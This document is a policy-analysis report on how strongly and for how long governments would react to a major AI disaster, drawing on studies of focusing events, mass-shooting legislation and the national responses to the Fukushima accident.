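# How strongly and for how long politics would react to a major AI disaster

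## Focusing events, and how to measure a political reaction

The political reaction to a disaster is whatever governments do differently because of it, such as holding hearings, issuing emergency orders, passing laws or setting up agencies. There is little direct experience to show how much of artificial intelligence (AI) governments would restrict, or for how long, if it plainly caused a disaster. Most of the evidence has to come from other kinds of disaster, such as oil spills, nuclear accidents, terrorist attacks and epidemics.

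The answer matters because some people who worry about advanced AI put their hopes in a warning shot, an incident that falls short of the worst case but persuades the public and politicians that a larger danger is real. Whether a warning shot would help depends on what the political reaction covers. A six-month ban on AI in hospitals would be a strong reaction by most standards, but it would not affect the next model a company develops.

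### How a disaster becomes a law

The standard account of how attention turns into law was published in 1984 by John Kingdon, an American political scientist. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes his framework as three streams. The first is problems competing for officials' attention. The second is proposals that specialists have already worked out. The third is politics, meaning which party governs, what interest groups want, and what elected officials take the national mood to be. Each stream runs mostly on its own. When they meet, a policy window opens and a law can pass, though DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress that the opportunity is often brief. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* summarizes Kingdon as saying that a window closes when the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, key people leave, or no single alternative emerges.

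Because time is short, officials mostly turn to policies that are already available. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Thomas Birkland (2019) gives the example of the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School. He and Regina Lawrence found that journalists and members of Congress blamed school shootings on guns, video games, music, lax parenting and thin funding for youth programs. Congress then approved harsher penalties and more money for school security, which were among the few measures it had both the power and the votes to pass. Similarly, if nobody has drafted a workable bill on training AI models before an AI disaster, legislators will probably pass a bill about something else.

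Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a politician's personal experience. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, his 1997 study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, narrowed it to events that meet several conditions:

- The event is sudden. It happens at a moment people can name, and the groups that would rather keep the issue quiet have no time to prepare.
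- It is relatively rare. Birkland later suggested that events may stop focusing attention once they become frequent.
- It does harm, or reveals that harm could come. A near miss can therefore qualify. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did no visible damage, and Congress still debated it at length.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community of interest. A plane crash draws more attention than car accidents scattered across a country, although flying is statistically safer than driving.
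- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, so officials get no head start in defining the problem.

Birkland called such an event a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can predict how much attention it will draw. He looked for effects over the two years after each event. His measurements are part of the statistical evidence on disasters and lawmaking.

Gradual job loss from AI fails most of these conditions, however much harm it does. It doesn't happen on a single day, it is spread over many firms and regions, and economists may follow the figures for months before most of the public notices. Kingdon treated the unemployment rate as an indicator, a statistic that tracks a problem as it gets better or worse. Indicators can open policy windows too, but he thought they often needed a push from something more dramatic. A single enormous layoff that a company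 openly attributed to AI would come closer to Birkland's definition.

COVID-19 is a harder case because, as DeLeo and colleagues found, it met Birkland's conditions only in part. The pandemic was harmful and relatively rare, but it was global, and it was not sudden for American policymakers. Chinese officials reported the first cluster of cases on December 31, 2019, and the first known community spread in the United States came in late February. American officials also knew before the public did. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activated its incident management structure on January 7, while widespread news coverage began only in February and March.

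The pandemic dominated politics anyway. Using data from 1995 to 2020, DeLeo and colleagues estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with almost 70% more entries in the *Congressional Record* and over 300% more stories in *The New York Times*. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The estimates rest on nine months of pandemic data, and DeLeo and colleagues seem to have read their model's coefficients directly as percentages, which would understate the effect for that kind of model. They conclude that indicators and focusing events lie on a continuum, and that a slow harm can act like a sudden one if the numbers climb fast enough. By that reasoning, unemployment caused by AI might produce a reaction if it rose by millions within a few months, but not if the same losses were spread over a decade.

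Few events have drawn more attention than COVID-19, but the lasting political result was small and partly a backlash. Congress enacted eleven COVID-19 laws between March and the third quarter of 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion, but they paid for relief and response, and none was designed to prevent the next pandemic. *Learning from Crisis*, by Anderson, Albright and colleagues, counted 373 public health bills related to COVID-19 in the state legislatures from 2020 to 2022, of which 68 passed. Bills with sponsors from both parties passed much more often (23 of 50) than bills with sponsors from only one (40 of 307). By the spring of 2023, almost all the states' emergency declarations had expired, and several states had limited governors' emergency powers or banned vaccination requirements.

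### What happens when attention fades

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes how public interest in a problem rises and falls, a pattern Downs called the issue-attention cycle. At first, only experts and interest groups are alarmed by a bad condition. A dramatic series of events then brings "alarmed discovery" by the public, along with great confidence that the government can solve the problem quickly. Next, people begin to see what a solution would cost and what sacrifices it would require of those who benefit from the present arrangement. Some grow discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, others get bored, and a newer problem takes the issue's place. In the last stage, the problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

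Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle, typically those that directly hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. A single AI disaster could easily fit this description. Its victims would be few compared with the people who use AI at work or own shares in the companies that make it, and the dramatic pictures would stop after a few weeks.

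He also argued that the agencies and programs created at the peak of interest "almost always persist". Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his account on 2,071 cases in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade; two thirds of the changes in environmental policy, for example, fell in the 1970s. In the areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. The government more often replaced the new bodies with successors that did related work than abolished them outright. This supports Downs, although part of the increase may reflect the general growth of the federal government. A surviving agency is also weaker evidence than a surviving restriction, because an agency can keep its name and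 staff while its rules soften.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones (2000) argue in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* that American policy on a given subject usually stays almost unchanged for years and then changes abruptly, a pattern known as punctuated equilibrium. They attribute the stability to a policy monopoly, in which a small circle of officials and interest groups controls a subject, protected by rules that keep outsiders away and by a favorable public image of the policy. The monopoly produces negative feedback, in which pressure for change meets counter-pressure, much as a thermostat adds heat when the temperature falls. Under positive feedback, change leads to more change. Politicians talk about a danger because voters worry about it, voters worry more because politicians talk about it, and the small circle loses control of the subject.

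Looking only at disasters can lead people to overestimate their effects, as the history of American nuclear power shows. Birkland recounts from the pair's earlier work that the image of nuclear power as cheap and safe had already given way to one of risk before the Three Mile Island accident, and that the closed system that promoted the industry had collapsed by 1974, five years before it. Many people still believe that the accident ended the industry's growth. A disaster can speed up a change that is already under way and then be credited with all of it. An AI disaster would also happen amid existing trends in opinion and regulation, and its apparent effect would depend a good deal on them.

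The accounts differ most over how long a restriction keeps its force. Kingdon's framework explains how a law passes but offers little on how long it survives. Downs's account implies that a new AI regulator would probably outlast the public's interest, but with less money and political support than its founders expected. Birkland is more hopeful about lasting change. DeLeo and colleagues contrast him with Downs on this point and cite the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill broke a long deadlock.

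In Baumgartner and Jones's account, the outcome depends largely on whether the shock breaks the existing policy monopoly. If it does, a new arrangement forms, and the resistance to change that used to protect the industry protects the restriction instead, perhaps for decades. Germany's nuclear phaseout after the 2011 Fukushima accident looks like an example. If the monopoly survives, the companies mobilize and policy returns to roughly where it was. Slow, steady erosion as the costs become clear would therefore favor Downs, while a split between quick reversals and very long-lived rules, with few cases in between, would favor Baumgartner and Jones.

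### Why a rule on release may leave training alone

How long a restriction lasts matters less if it covers the wrong activity. That mistake is easy to make with AI because most of the work on a model happens before the public sees it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Its developer first trains it by running many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model can predict text and other data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out longer tasks. Staff test the model during and after training for general ability and for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems. Employees may also use it in their own work, including work on the next model, well before customers can.

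The developer then releases the model, usually by keeping the weights on servers it controls and selling access. Sometimes it publishes the weights instead, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download and run it, and nobody can recall it. Another company or a public agency, called the deployer, may put the model into a product or service before it reaches the user. In this report, frontier development means training, internal testing and internal use, and deployment means release and everything after it.

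Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that has not passed a safety test. The developer could still train the model, use it internally and start on its successor. Such a law could do much to prevent misuse, where a person uses an AI system to cause harm, provided nobody steals the weights. It would do little to prevent loss of control, where a system acts against its developer's intentions, if that happened during an internal test. Because sales of released models help pay for training, a long and general ban on release would eventually slow development too, though a short or narrow one probably would not.

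### Four yardsticks

Reactions to oil spills, hijackings and AI failures can be compared only on common measures. The four most useful are which step the reaction reached, what it targeted, how strict it was and how long it lasted.

A political reaction can reach one of two steps, agenda change or policy change. Agenda change means more hearings, bills and news coverage. Birkland suggests measuring this by counting bills, witnesses before Congress, and newspaper and television stories. Policy change means a binding new law, order or rule. The 373 state bills on public health were agenda change. Only the 68 that passed could count as policy change, and some of those urged action without requiring it.

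A rule's target is the activity it restricts, which can be use, deployment in a product or service, release, or training. A rule can have more than one target. A rule that names "AI companies" may still regulate only what they sell.

Strictness is how much of the targeted activity the rule stops. A duty to report accidents stops nothing by itself. A required test delays some projects and blocks a few, and a moratorium, a temporary official halt, stops them all. Birkland draws a related distinction between two kinds of learning, adjusting a practice and questioning whether to do it at all. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the United States could inspect tankers more carefully or question whether to drill for oil in Alaska. He does not claim that disasters often lead to either kind.

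Duration is the time from the day a rule takes effect until it expires or the government repeals or weakens it. Some laws have a sunset clause, which makes them expire unless legislators renew them. Weakening has to count because a law can formally remain in force long after exemptions have ended its practical effect.

An invented case shows how to apply the yardsticks. A power company in the American Midwest licenses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to balance its grid. In January the agent misreads a fault and cuts power to two states for three days, and 140 people die of cold. The event is sudden, rare, deadly and confined to a region, and the governors learn of it when everyone else does, so it meets all of Birkland's conditions. Over the next few years, governments respond as follows.

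| Response | Step reached | Target | Strictness | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress holds eleven hearings and members introduce forty general AI bills | Agenda change | None yet | None | Most activity ends within a year |
| Governors order AI agents off grid controls | Policy change | Deployers | High: a complete halt | 90 days |
| Congress requires a human operator to approve major switching commands | Policy change | Deployers | Moderate | Five years, under a sunset clause |
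| A federal rule requires outside tests before developers release models for use in power grids | Policy change | Release | Moderate | Three years, until exemptions weaken it |
| A senator proposes licenses for large training runs, and the bill dies in committee | Agenda change | Training, had it passed | High, had it passed | None |

Newspapers would reasonably call this a crackdown, even though the strictest measure ends by spring, the longest-lasting one covers how power companies operate their switches, and the developer can legally keep training a successor throughout.

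## Statistical studies of attention and lawmaking after disasters

The invented blackout shows what a reaction might include, but not how likely each part would be. Several researchers have approached that question by taking long lists of disasters, including many forgotten ones, and counting what journalists and governments did afterwards. None of the lists includes an AI disaster, but they can still show which features of an event and the politics around it usually accompany a strong reaction.

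### Why earthquakes changed more laws than hurricanes

Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and measures attention through news coverage and testimony before Congress. In *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, a lecture on this research, Birkland (2005) lists five things he expects to push a disaster up the political agenda: the amount of news coverage, the deaths and damage, how wide an area the event affects, how many groups speak up about it, and whether those groups like or dislike existing policy.

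This model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, which Birkland attributes to the greater political activity around earthquakes. A large community of seismologists and engineers pressed for a national earthquake program, and Congress created one in 1977, thirteen years after an earthquake in Alaska prompted the first ideas for a national policy. The equivalent program for windstorms came in 2004. Testimony to Congress also differed. Witnesses discussing a particular earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief, while those discussing earthquakes in general talked about the national program, which aims to reduce future damage. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about relief in both cases.

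Birkland matched 16 laws, programs and official studies to earthquakes, most of them in California. Five followed the 1971 San Fernando earthquake. Two California laws of 1986 followed an earthquake in Mexico City the year before, so a disaster abroad can be enough to prompt a law if people at home have a proposal ready. The only hurricane he found to have had a comparable influence on state policy was Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992.

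Organized experts are one of several differences between earthquakes and hurricanes, and comparing only these two hazards can't separate the effects of those differences. Forecasters can warn of a hurricane, which makes it less dreaded, and large earthquakes have repeatedly struck the same state. Protection against earthquakes relies on engineering, while protection against hurricanes relies on limits to land use, which are generally unpopular.

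The other half of the comparison gives less reason to expect that an AI disaster would settle the matter. The *Exxon Valdez* spill broke a fourteen-year deadlock, but Three Mile Island had less concrete results, which Birkland connects with the invisibility of the damage and an already highly polarized political arena. Like earthquakes, AI has a community of specialists who have worked on its dangers for years, but like nuclear power, it also has an industry to defend. Earthquakes have no such industry, although California's boosters did play down those of 1906 and 1925.

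Voters give politicians a further reason to prefer relief to prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined records of natural disasters, government spending and election returns. They found that voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet they estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. After an AI disaster, compensating the victims would probably be the safest vote for politicians. Voters would find it harder to reward limits on AI training, because they wouldn't see the disasters those limits prevented.

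### What else is in the news

In May 1999, a storm killed 278 people in India. On the same day, a student wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine shooting. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. The US ambassador had declared a disaster two days after that storm, which released aid.

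Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether news coverage of disasters affects US relief. They examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US networks' evening news covered around 10% of them, and the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, the first US agency to respond to most disasters abroad, sent relief to 19%.

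Worse disasters attract both more coverage and more relief, so comparing covered disasters with ignored ones would reveal little about whether coverage itself increases relief. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used two instrumental variables, factors that fill the news but are unrelated to how badly a disaster's victims need help. One was whether the Olympic Games were taking place. The other, which they call news pressure, was the number of minutes that a typical broadcast gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.

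An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure (two standard deviations) lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. The Olympics lowered them by about 5 and 6 points. From these figures, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points, with a standard error of 25, for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. The average effect across all disasters is probably no more than 16 points, because the largest ones get relief with or without coverage and most small ones get none either way.

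They also expressed their results in numbers of deaths. The table shows how many deaths a disaster in the first situation must cause, compared with one in the second, to have the same chance of relief or coverage.

| First situation | Second situation | Outcome | Deaths needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest news pressure | Lowest news pressure | US relief | 6 times as many |
| During the Olympics | An ordinary day | US relief | 3 times as many |
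| Africa | Europe | Television coverage | 45 times as many |
| Food shortage | Volcanic disaster | Television coverage | About 39,000 times as many |

The last ratio is based on only 38 food shortages and 102 volcanic disasters, so it is best read as very large rather than exact. It fits Birkland's view that sudden events focus attention and slow ones usually don't. It might take far more deaths spread over months, for example from chatbots' bad medical advice, to get the same coverage as deaths in a single accident.

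Timing should matter most for AI incidents of moderate size. One that killed a dozen people could pass with little notice in the week of a presidential election but might lead the news for days in a quiet June. A catastrophe would get attention whenever it happened, much as the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was, in Eisensee and Strömberg's words, "certain to receive relief." They also studied a decision that is easy for a government to make. For most of their study period, a disaster declaration let an ambassador spend up to $25,000 without asking Congress, and nobody lobbied against it. News could have a much smaller effect on a contested law.

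As a side result, they found that the networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type, on another continent, in the previous three days. The researchers had expected that viewers and editors might tire of disasters instead. Two AI accidents in one week might therefore get more attention than the same two a year apart. Over years, frequent events could still lose their force, as Birkland suggests.

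### More bills, but in which direction

Gun policy is a closer parallel to AI regulation because it involves binding laws, organized interests and a dispute over what the law should be. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 enacted gun laws from all 50 US states between 1990 and 2014. It compares states that had just had a mass shooting with states that had not, controlling for each state's usual legislative activity and trend and for nationwide changes in each year.

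A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the state by 15% over the following year, or about 2.4 bills in an average state. Each additional death added 2.3%, and each hour of gun-related news on the national networks was associated with 13% more bills. Mass shootings caused only 0.13% of American gun deaths, but each death in a mass shooting led to as many bills as about 125 ordinary gun homicides, an estimate that Luca and colleagues call imprecise.

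The number of enacted laws loosening gun restrictions, however, roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting in states with Republican-controlled legislatures. After a 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, for example, Florida legislators allowed teachers to carry guns in schools, on the theory that armed staff could stop an attacker. Luca and colleagues found that mass shootings had no significant effect on laws in states with Democratic legislatures, and none overall on laws tightening restrictions.

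Luca and colleagues suggest that each party acts on the issues it is known for, and that gun owners were better organized during those years. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. Poliquin later told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected this to change, because gun-control advocates were now better informed and had specific policies to promote whenever guns made the news.

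There are two reasons for caution about the results on enacted laws. First, Luca and colleagues hired people to read the laws, and these readers agreed that a law clearly tightened or loosened restrictions in only 37% of cases. The analysis of direction leaves out the rest. Second, shootings that killed ten or more people did lead to more laws that tightened restrictions, under both parties. That result depends on only 11 combinations of state and year, but it is the one most relevant to a major disaster.

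Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, scored 14,585 state legislators on gun policy using their votes from 2011 to 2022, then checked whether the 90 who had a mass shooting in their district voted differently afterwards. The estimated average change was close to zero, and the 95% confidence interval excludes shifts larger than about a fifth of the typical spread among legislators. School shootings and shootings with nine or more deaths made no detectable difference either.

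The two studies are compatible because a shooting can lead a majority to bring forward bills it already favored while hardly anyone changes sides. Chen and Kappelman also interviewed five Californian legislators. One Republican said party leaders had warned that each tweet about gun control would cost a million dollars in the next election. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm the threat, but confirmed that the legislator posted nothing on a gun proposal for 181 days after the shooting.

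If the parties had already taken fixed positions on AI regulation when a disaster came, these results suggest that legislators would introduce many more bills, but would pass what the governing party already wanted. That might be a licensing law for large training runs, or public money for AI systems that defend against other AI systems. Such funding would be the counterpart of arming teachers, and would speed up frontier development. Before the parties take fixed positions, a disaster could change more minds than shootings do on guns.

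### Accidents as signals

Mass shootings get far more attention per death than other homicides, and some accidents that kill nobody get more than either. One way to describe this is to say that an accident's harm to society grows faster than its death toll. The harm from an accident that kills N people would be proportional to N^α, with α greater than 1. If α were 1.5, one accident with 100 deaths would count for 1,000 units of harm, while 100 accidents with one death each would count for 100 in total.

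The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues rejected this approach in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984). They argued that no formula based on the number of deaths would be adequate, partly because people treat an accident as a signal of future trouble. A train crash can kill many people and cause little public alarm, since people understand trains and the crash gives them no reason to expect worse, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor may cause great alarm because it suggests that experts do not fully control the technology.

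Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) explains which technologies have this "signal value." In the surveys it reviews, people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities, and the ratings mostly reduced to two. The first is dread, which combines a feeling of lacking control, the possibility of catastrophe and the fear of death. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. People judged accidents most informative as warnings when the hazard scored high on both, as nuclear power did.

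The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody at the time, but in Eisensee and Strömberg's data, US television networks gave their top stories more time on March 31, 1979, three days after the accident began, than on any other day that year.

In 1988, Slovic, the geographer Roger Kasperson and others proposed a broader account, the social amplification of risk. Information about an accident passes through journalists, agencies, activists and ordinary conversation, and each can strengthen or weaken it. The public's response then has further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new rules, which may reach companies that had nothing to do with the accident. The framework is good for describing what happened after a famous accident but much less useful for prediction, because it allows for both amplification and its opposite without a way to tell in advance which will occur.

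An AI system that acted against its developer's intentions, for reasons nobody could explain, would probably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. A fraud carried out with a chatbot looks more like ordinary crime. Loss of control might therefore provoke a stronger reaction than misuse with the same number of victims, and one more likely to concern the technology itself. But this inference depends on surveys of how people judge hazards, and alarm does not lead directly to laws. AI may also become more familiar, and people who use it at work every day may come to regard its failures as they regard car crashes.

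A disaster's signal also depends on what its audience already knew. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, notes that the attacks of September 11, 2001, added little to what was known about the risk of terrorism but greatly changed how the public saw it. Similarly, AI researchers might think an accident confirmed a problem they already knew about, while most voters were hearing of it for the first time.

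### How fast attention fades

In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, the first news story about a disaster usually aired within a few days. The chance of a first story then fell rapidly until about day 20 and stayed roughly constant afterward. Of the disasters the networks covered, 85% were in the news on only one day.

These were mostly foreign disasters of modest size, and a catastrophe at home can hold attention much longer. The day with the highest news pressure in 2002 was September 11, when the networks covered the first anniversary of the attacks. Downs's issue-attention cycle includes occasional revivals of interest like this one.

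A disaster can affect a legislature's agenda for months after news coverage of it fades. Luca and colleagues found 15% more gun bills in the year after a shooting, even though state legislatures often have to wait for their next session to consider new ones. Executive orders do not have to wait for a session, which is a reason to expect the first restrictions after an AI disaster to come from presidents, governors and agencies.

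These studies measure whether a reaction occurs and how large it is at first, but none tracked how long the new laws kept their force. Evidence on durability has to come mainly from histories of particular restrictions.

### What the famous cases leave out

Lists of focusing events usually consist of events that people remember, and people remember them partly because something changed afterwards. Suppose 100 AI incidents occur and 5 lead to a binding law. Ten years later, people remember 8 incidents, including all 5 that led to laws. Anyone working from memory would conclude that 63% of incidents produce a law, when the true figure is 5%. Birkland's table of earthquake laws has this weakness because it starts from the laws, so it leaves out earthquakes that led to none.

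The votes of John McKinney, the Republican leader in Connecticut's state senate, are weak evidence that shootings change legislators' minds. He represented the town where the 2012 Sandy Hook Elementary School shooting took place, and he helped to pass a strict gun law the next year. Chen and Kappelman's scores show him moving sharply toward gun control, but when they assigned imaginary shootings to legislators at random, shifts as large as his turned up just as often. Their figures also show that almost all of his movement had already happened by the 2012 session, before the shooting that December. Even so, the shooting may well have been the reason Connecticut passed the law.

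Counting every event creates the opposite problem, because most events on a long list are small. An average over 5,212 natural disasters is a poor guide to the effects of the worst five, and a major AI disaster would belong with the worst. Both gun studies also compare places near a shooting with places farther away, so they cannot detect a shooting that changes politics everywhere at once. A disaster that frightened the whole country would be that kind of event, so the near-zero effect in Chen and Kappelman's study should not be used to forecast the reaction to it.

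Most of this evidence is also American. Fetzer and Garg (2025) provide a partial check, using 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries to measure how much coverage a disaster received in other countries. Coverage rose strongly with the number of deaths and was greater for earthquakes, accidents and wildfires than for floods, droughts and extreme temperatures, so American television is not alone in giving more coverage to sudden events. The study did not examine lawmaking. A government with a secure parliamentary majority can usually pass a law more easily than a divided Congress can, so American figures may understate how often disasters lead to laws in other democracies.

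## How countries responded to Fukushima

Dozens of governments reacted to the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant at the same time, so comparing their responses can help explain why one government shuts down an industry while its neighbor carries on. Averages over many disasters can't explain that. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan's northeastern coast caused a tsunami that flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people fled, and some areas are still unlivable, as Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*.

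Outside Japan, the accident did almost no physical harm. Germany, China and the United States received the same news about reactor risks, so their responses must have differed mostly because of domestic conditions. The comparison has limits, because conditions such as Green parties and coal reserves were not randomly assigned to countries, and several of them tend to occur together. Still, an AI disaster might well also strike only one or two countries while many others are running similar models.

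### Germany's second phaseout

Germany's response was the strictest outside Japan. The country had decided to give up nuclear power once before, although people often describe its response to Fukushima as a panic.

Germany's Greens, a party with roots in the anti-nuclear protests of the 1970s, first joined a national government in 1998, as junior partners of the Social Democrats. The new government negotiated a nuclear exit with the power companies. Their 2001 agreement capped the electricity each plant could produce from the start of 2000, and an act of April 22, 2002, made the caps law (Federal Constitutional Court, 2020). A plant that used up its allowance had to close. The law set no closing dates, but the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is affiliated with the Greens, writes in *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit* that the deal meant closing every plant by 2022.

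Angela Merkel's coalition of conservatives and liberals changed course in December 2010. It gave the plants larger allowances, worth about twelve more years of operation on average, which would have kept the last of them running into the mid-2030s. The Social Democrats and Greens, by then in opposition, promised to undo the extension. The accident happened three months later, and events moved quickly:

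- On March 14, the government announced a three-month moratorium. The seven oldest reactors went offline, and an eighth that was already out of service stayed off. All the plants had to undergo a stress test, according to BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety.
- On March 27, Merkel's party lost an election in Baden-Württemberg, a rich southern state with four reactors, which it had governed since 1953. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24% and went on to lead a state government for the first time.
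- At the end of May, an Ethics Commission that Merkel had appointed concluded that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade.
- On June 30, the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted 513 to 79 for a new law, which took effect on August 6. It canceled the extension, restored the allowances of 2002 and set a closing date for each reactor. Eight closed at once, and the last were due to close by the end of 2022.

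The election's influence is hard to determine. Merkel announced the moratorium before the defeat, so only the fear of losing could have affected that decision, and a dispute over a new railway station in Stuttgart was also hurting her party. In *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, the economist Zsuzsanna Csereklyei (2013) calls it debatable how much upcoming elections explain the phaseout. But the defeat did show other conservatives that defending nuclear power might lose them votes.

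How much the accident changed German nuclear policy depends on which earlier law is used for comparison. The law in force on March 10, 2011, had extended nuclear power into the mid-2030s, so the accident brought the end forward by more than a decade. Compared with the 2002 law, the end date barely moved, though the oldest reactors closed sooner and each reactor now had a fixed closing date as well as a limit on how much electricity it could generate. The accident revived an existing policy by persuading the governing parties to adopt what the opposition already wanted. This was still a large effect, because the conservatives led every government until late 2021 and would otherwise have had little reason to give up the extension.

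The new law survived a legal challenge from power companies. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*, the Constitutional Court upheld most of the law but found that it partly violated the companies' property rights. The judges objected that it offered no compensation for investments the companies had made because of the 2010 extension (Clean Energy Wire, 2016). The government later agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, and the closures continued.

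The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a harder test of Germany's nuclear phase-out. The liberals, now in a coalition with the Greens and Social Democrats, wanted to run the last three reactors well into 2024. The Greens reluctantly agreed to keep two on standby until the spring. According to DW's *Germany and nuclear power*, Chancellor Olaf Scholz ended the dispute by ordering that all three run until April 15, 2023. They closed that day, three and a half months later than planned.

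The German case suggests paying attention to AI restrictions that politicians have recently weakened, because restoring a rule takes less time than writing a new one. The closest American example is the requirement to report large training runs, which President Biden imposed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025.

The German law ended the commercial generation of nuclear electricity, but according to BASE's *Nuclear installations in Germany*, it did not affect research reactors or the facilities that supply nuclear fuel. A similar AI law would shut down commercial products but allow laboratories to keep operating.

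### What the closures cost

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phaseout cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The estimates are based on hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model of how the plants would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. The paper concludes that policymakers would have had to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phaseout worthwhile.

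Their 2019 working paper estimated a higher cost of about $12 billion a year and attributed over 70% of it to about 1,100 additional deaths annually. Their newer, lower cost estimate may imply fewer deaths. A later preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, covers all 17 reactors closed since 2011 and estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tons of avoidable greenhouse gas emissions in total. Spread over the twelve years to the last closure, that would be fewer than 500 deaths a year.

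These costs of closing reactors are not quite the same as the cost of reacting to Fukushima, because many of the reactors would have closed by now anyway under the 2002 law.

In Downs's account, support for a policy weakens as people notice its drawbacks. Support for Germany's nuclear phase-out took more than ten years to weaken, perhaps because nobody can identify which deaths from lung or heart disease were due to the extra coal. Fear of an electricity shortage did more than those deaths to reopen the question in 2022. A halt to AI development would also have drawbacks that are hard to see, such as delayed medical discoveries. But AI developers and their investors would lose money immediately, and they would make sure politicians knew about their losses.

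### Japan's policy recovered faster than its reactors

By May 2012 all of Japan's reactors had shut down, although the country never passed a law to end nuclear power. Its reactors have to stop for inspection about every thirteen months, and after the accident the authorities did not let them restart. Two ran for about a year from July 2012, and then Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015.

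In September 2012, Japan's governing Democratic Party proposed to give up nuclear power by the end of the 2030s. Voters removed it from office three months later, and the Liberal Democrats, who had governed while Japan built most of its reactors, abandoned the goal. But by then Japan had a new, more independent regulator, which issued much stricter safety standards in 2013. Local governments and courts could delay reactor restarts further.

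Japan's national policy kept moving back toward nuclear power. A 2023 law let reactors run for more than sixty years by not counting time they had spent idle, and the energy plan of February 2025 dropped an earlier promise to depend on nuclear power as little as possible. In January 2026, the company that owned the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear plant in the world. The trade press has begun to write about a revival, as in *Reactor Restart Rekindling Japan's Nuclear Renaissance* (Proctor, 2026).

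According to Yamaguchi, only 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident were back in operation by June 2026, even though Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was pushing to restart more and the country needed electricity during a global oil crisis. Three plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, will run out of space for spent fuel within five years.

The commitment to a phaseout therefore lasted a few months, but much of the practical restriction is still in place after fifteen years. One reason is that the reactors were already shut down and their owners needed permission to restart them, so every delay kept them shut. By contrast, AI developers in most places can now keep training until someone acts to stop them. A temporary halt to training could last much longer than planned if developers needed a regulator's approval to resume.

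Japan could restart reactors because many owners kept their idle ones in working order, whereas German owners began dismantling theirs. A halt to AI training would be even easier to reverse, because it would leave the chips and weights undamaged.

### Eight other governments

An early assessment by the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, found clear policy changes in several countries, particularly in Western Europe. According to a summary by the industry news agency NucNet, most countries that had nuclear power or planned to build it were still interested in it, and long-term plans in China and South Korea seemed to have changed little. The table shows what has happened since.

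| Country | First response | Binding change | Position in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Three-month moratorium; oldest reactors offline | 2011 law with a closing date for each reactor | No reactors since April 2023 and no plans to return |
| Japan | Reactors stayed off after inspections | New regulator (2012) and safety standards (2013) | 15 of 54 reactors restarted; government wants more |
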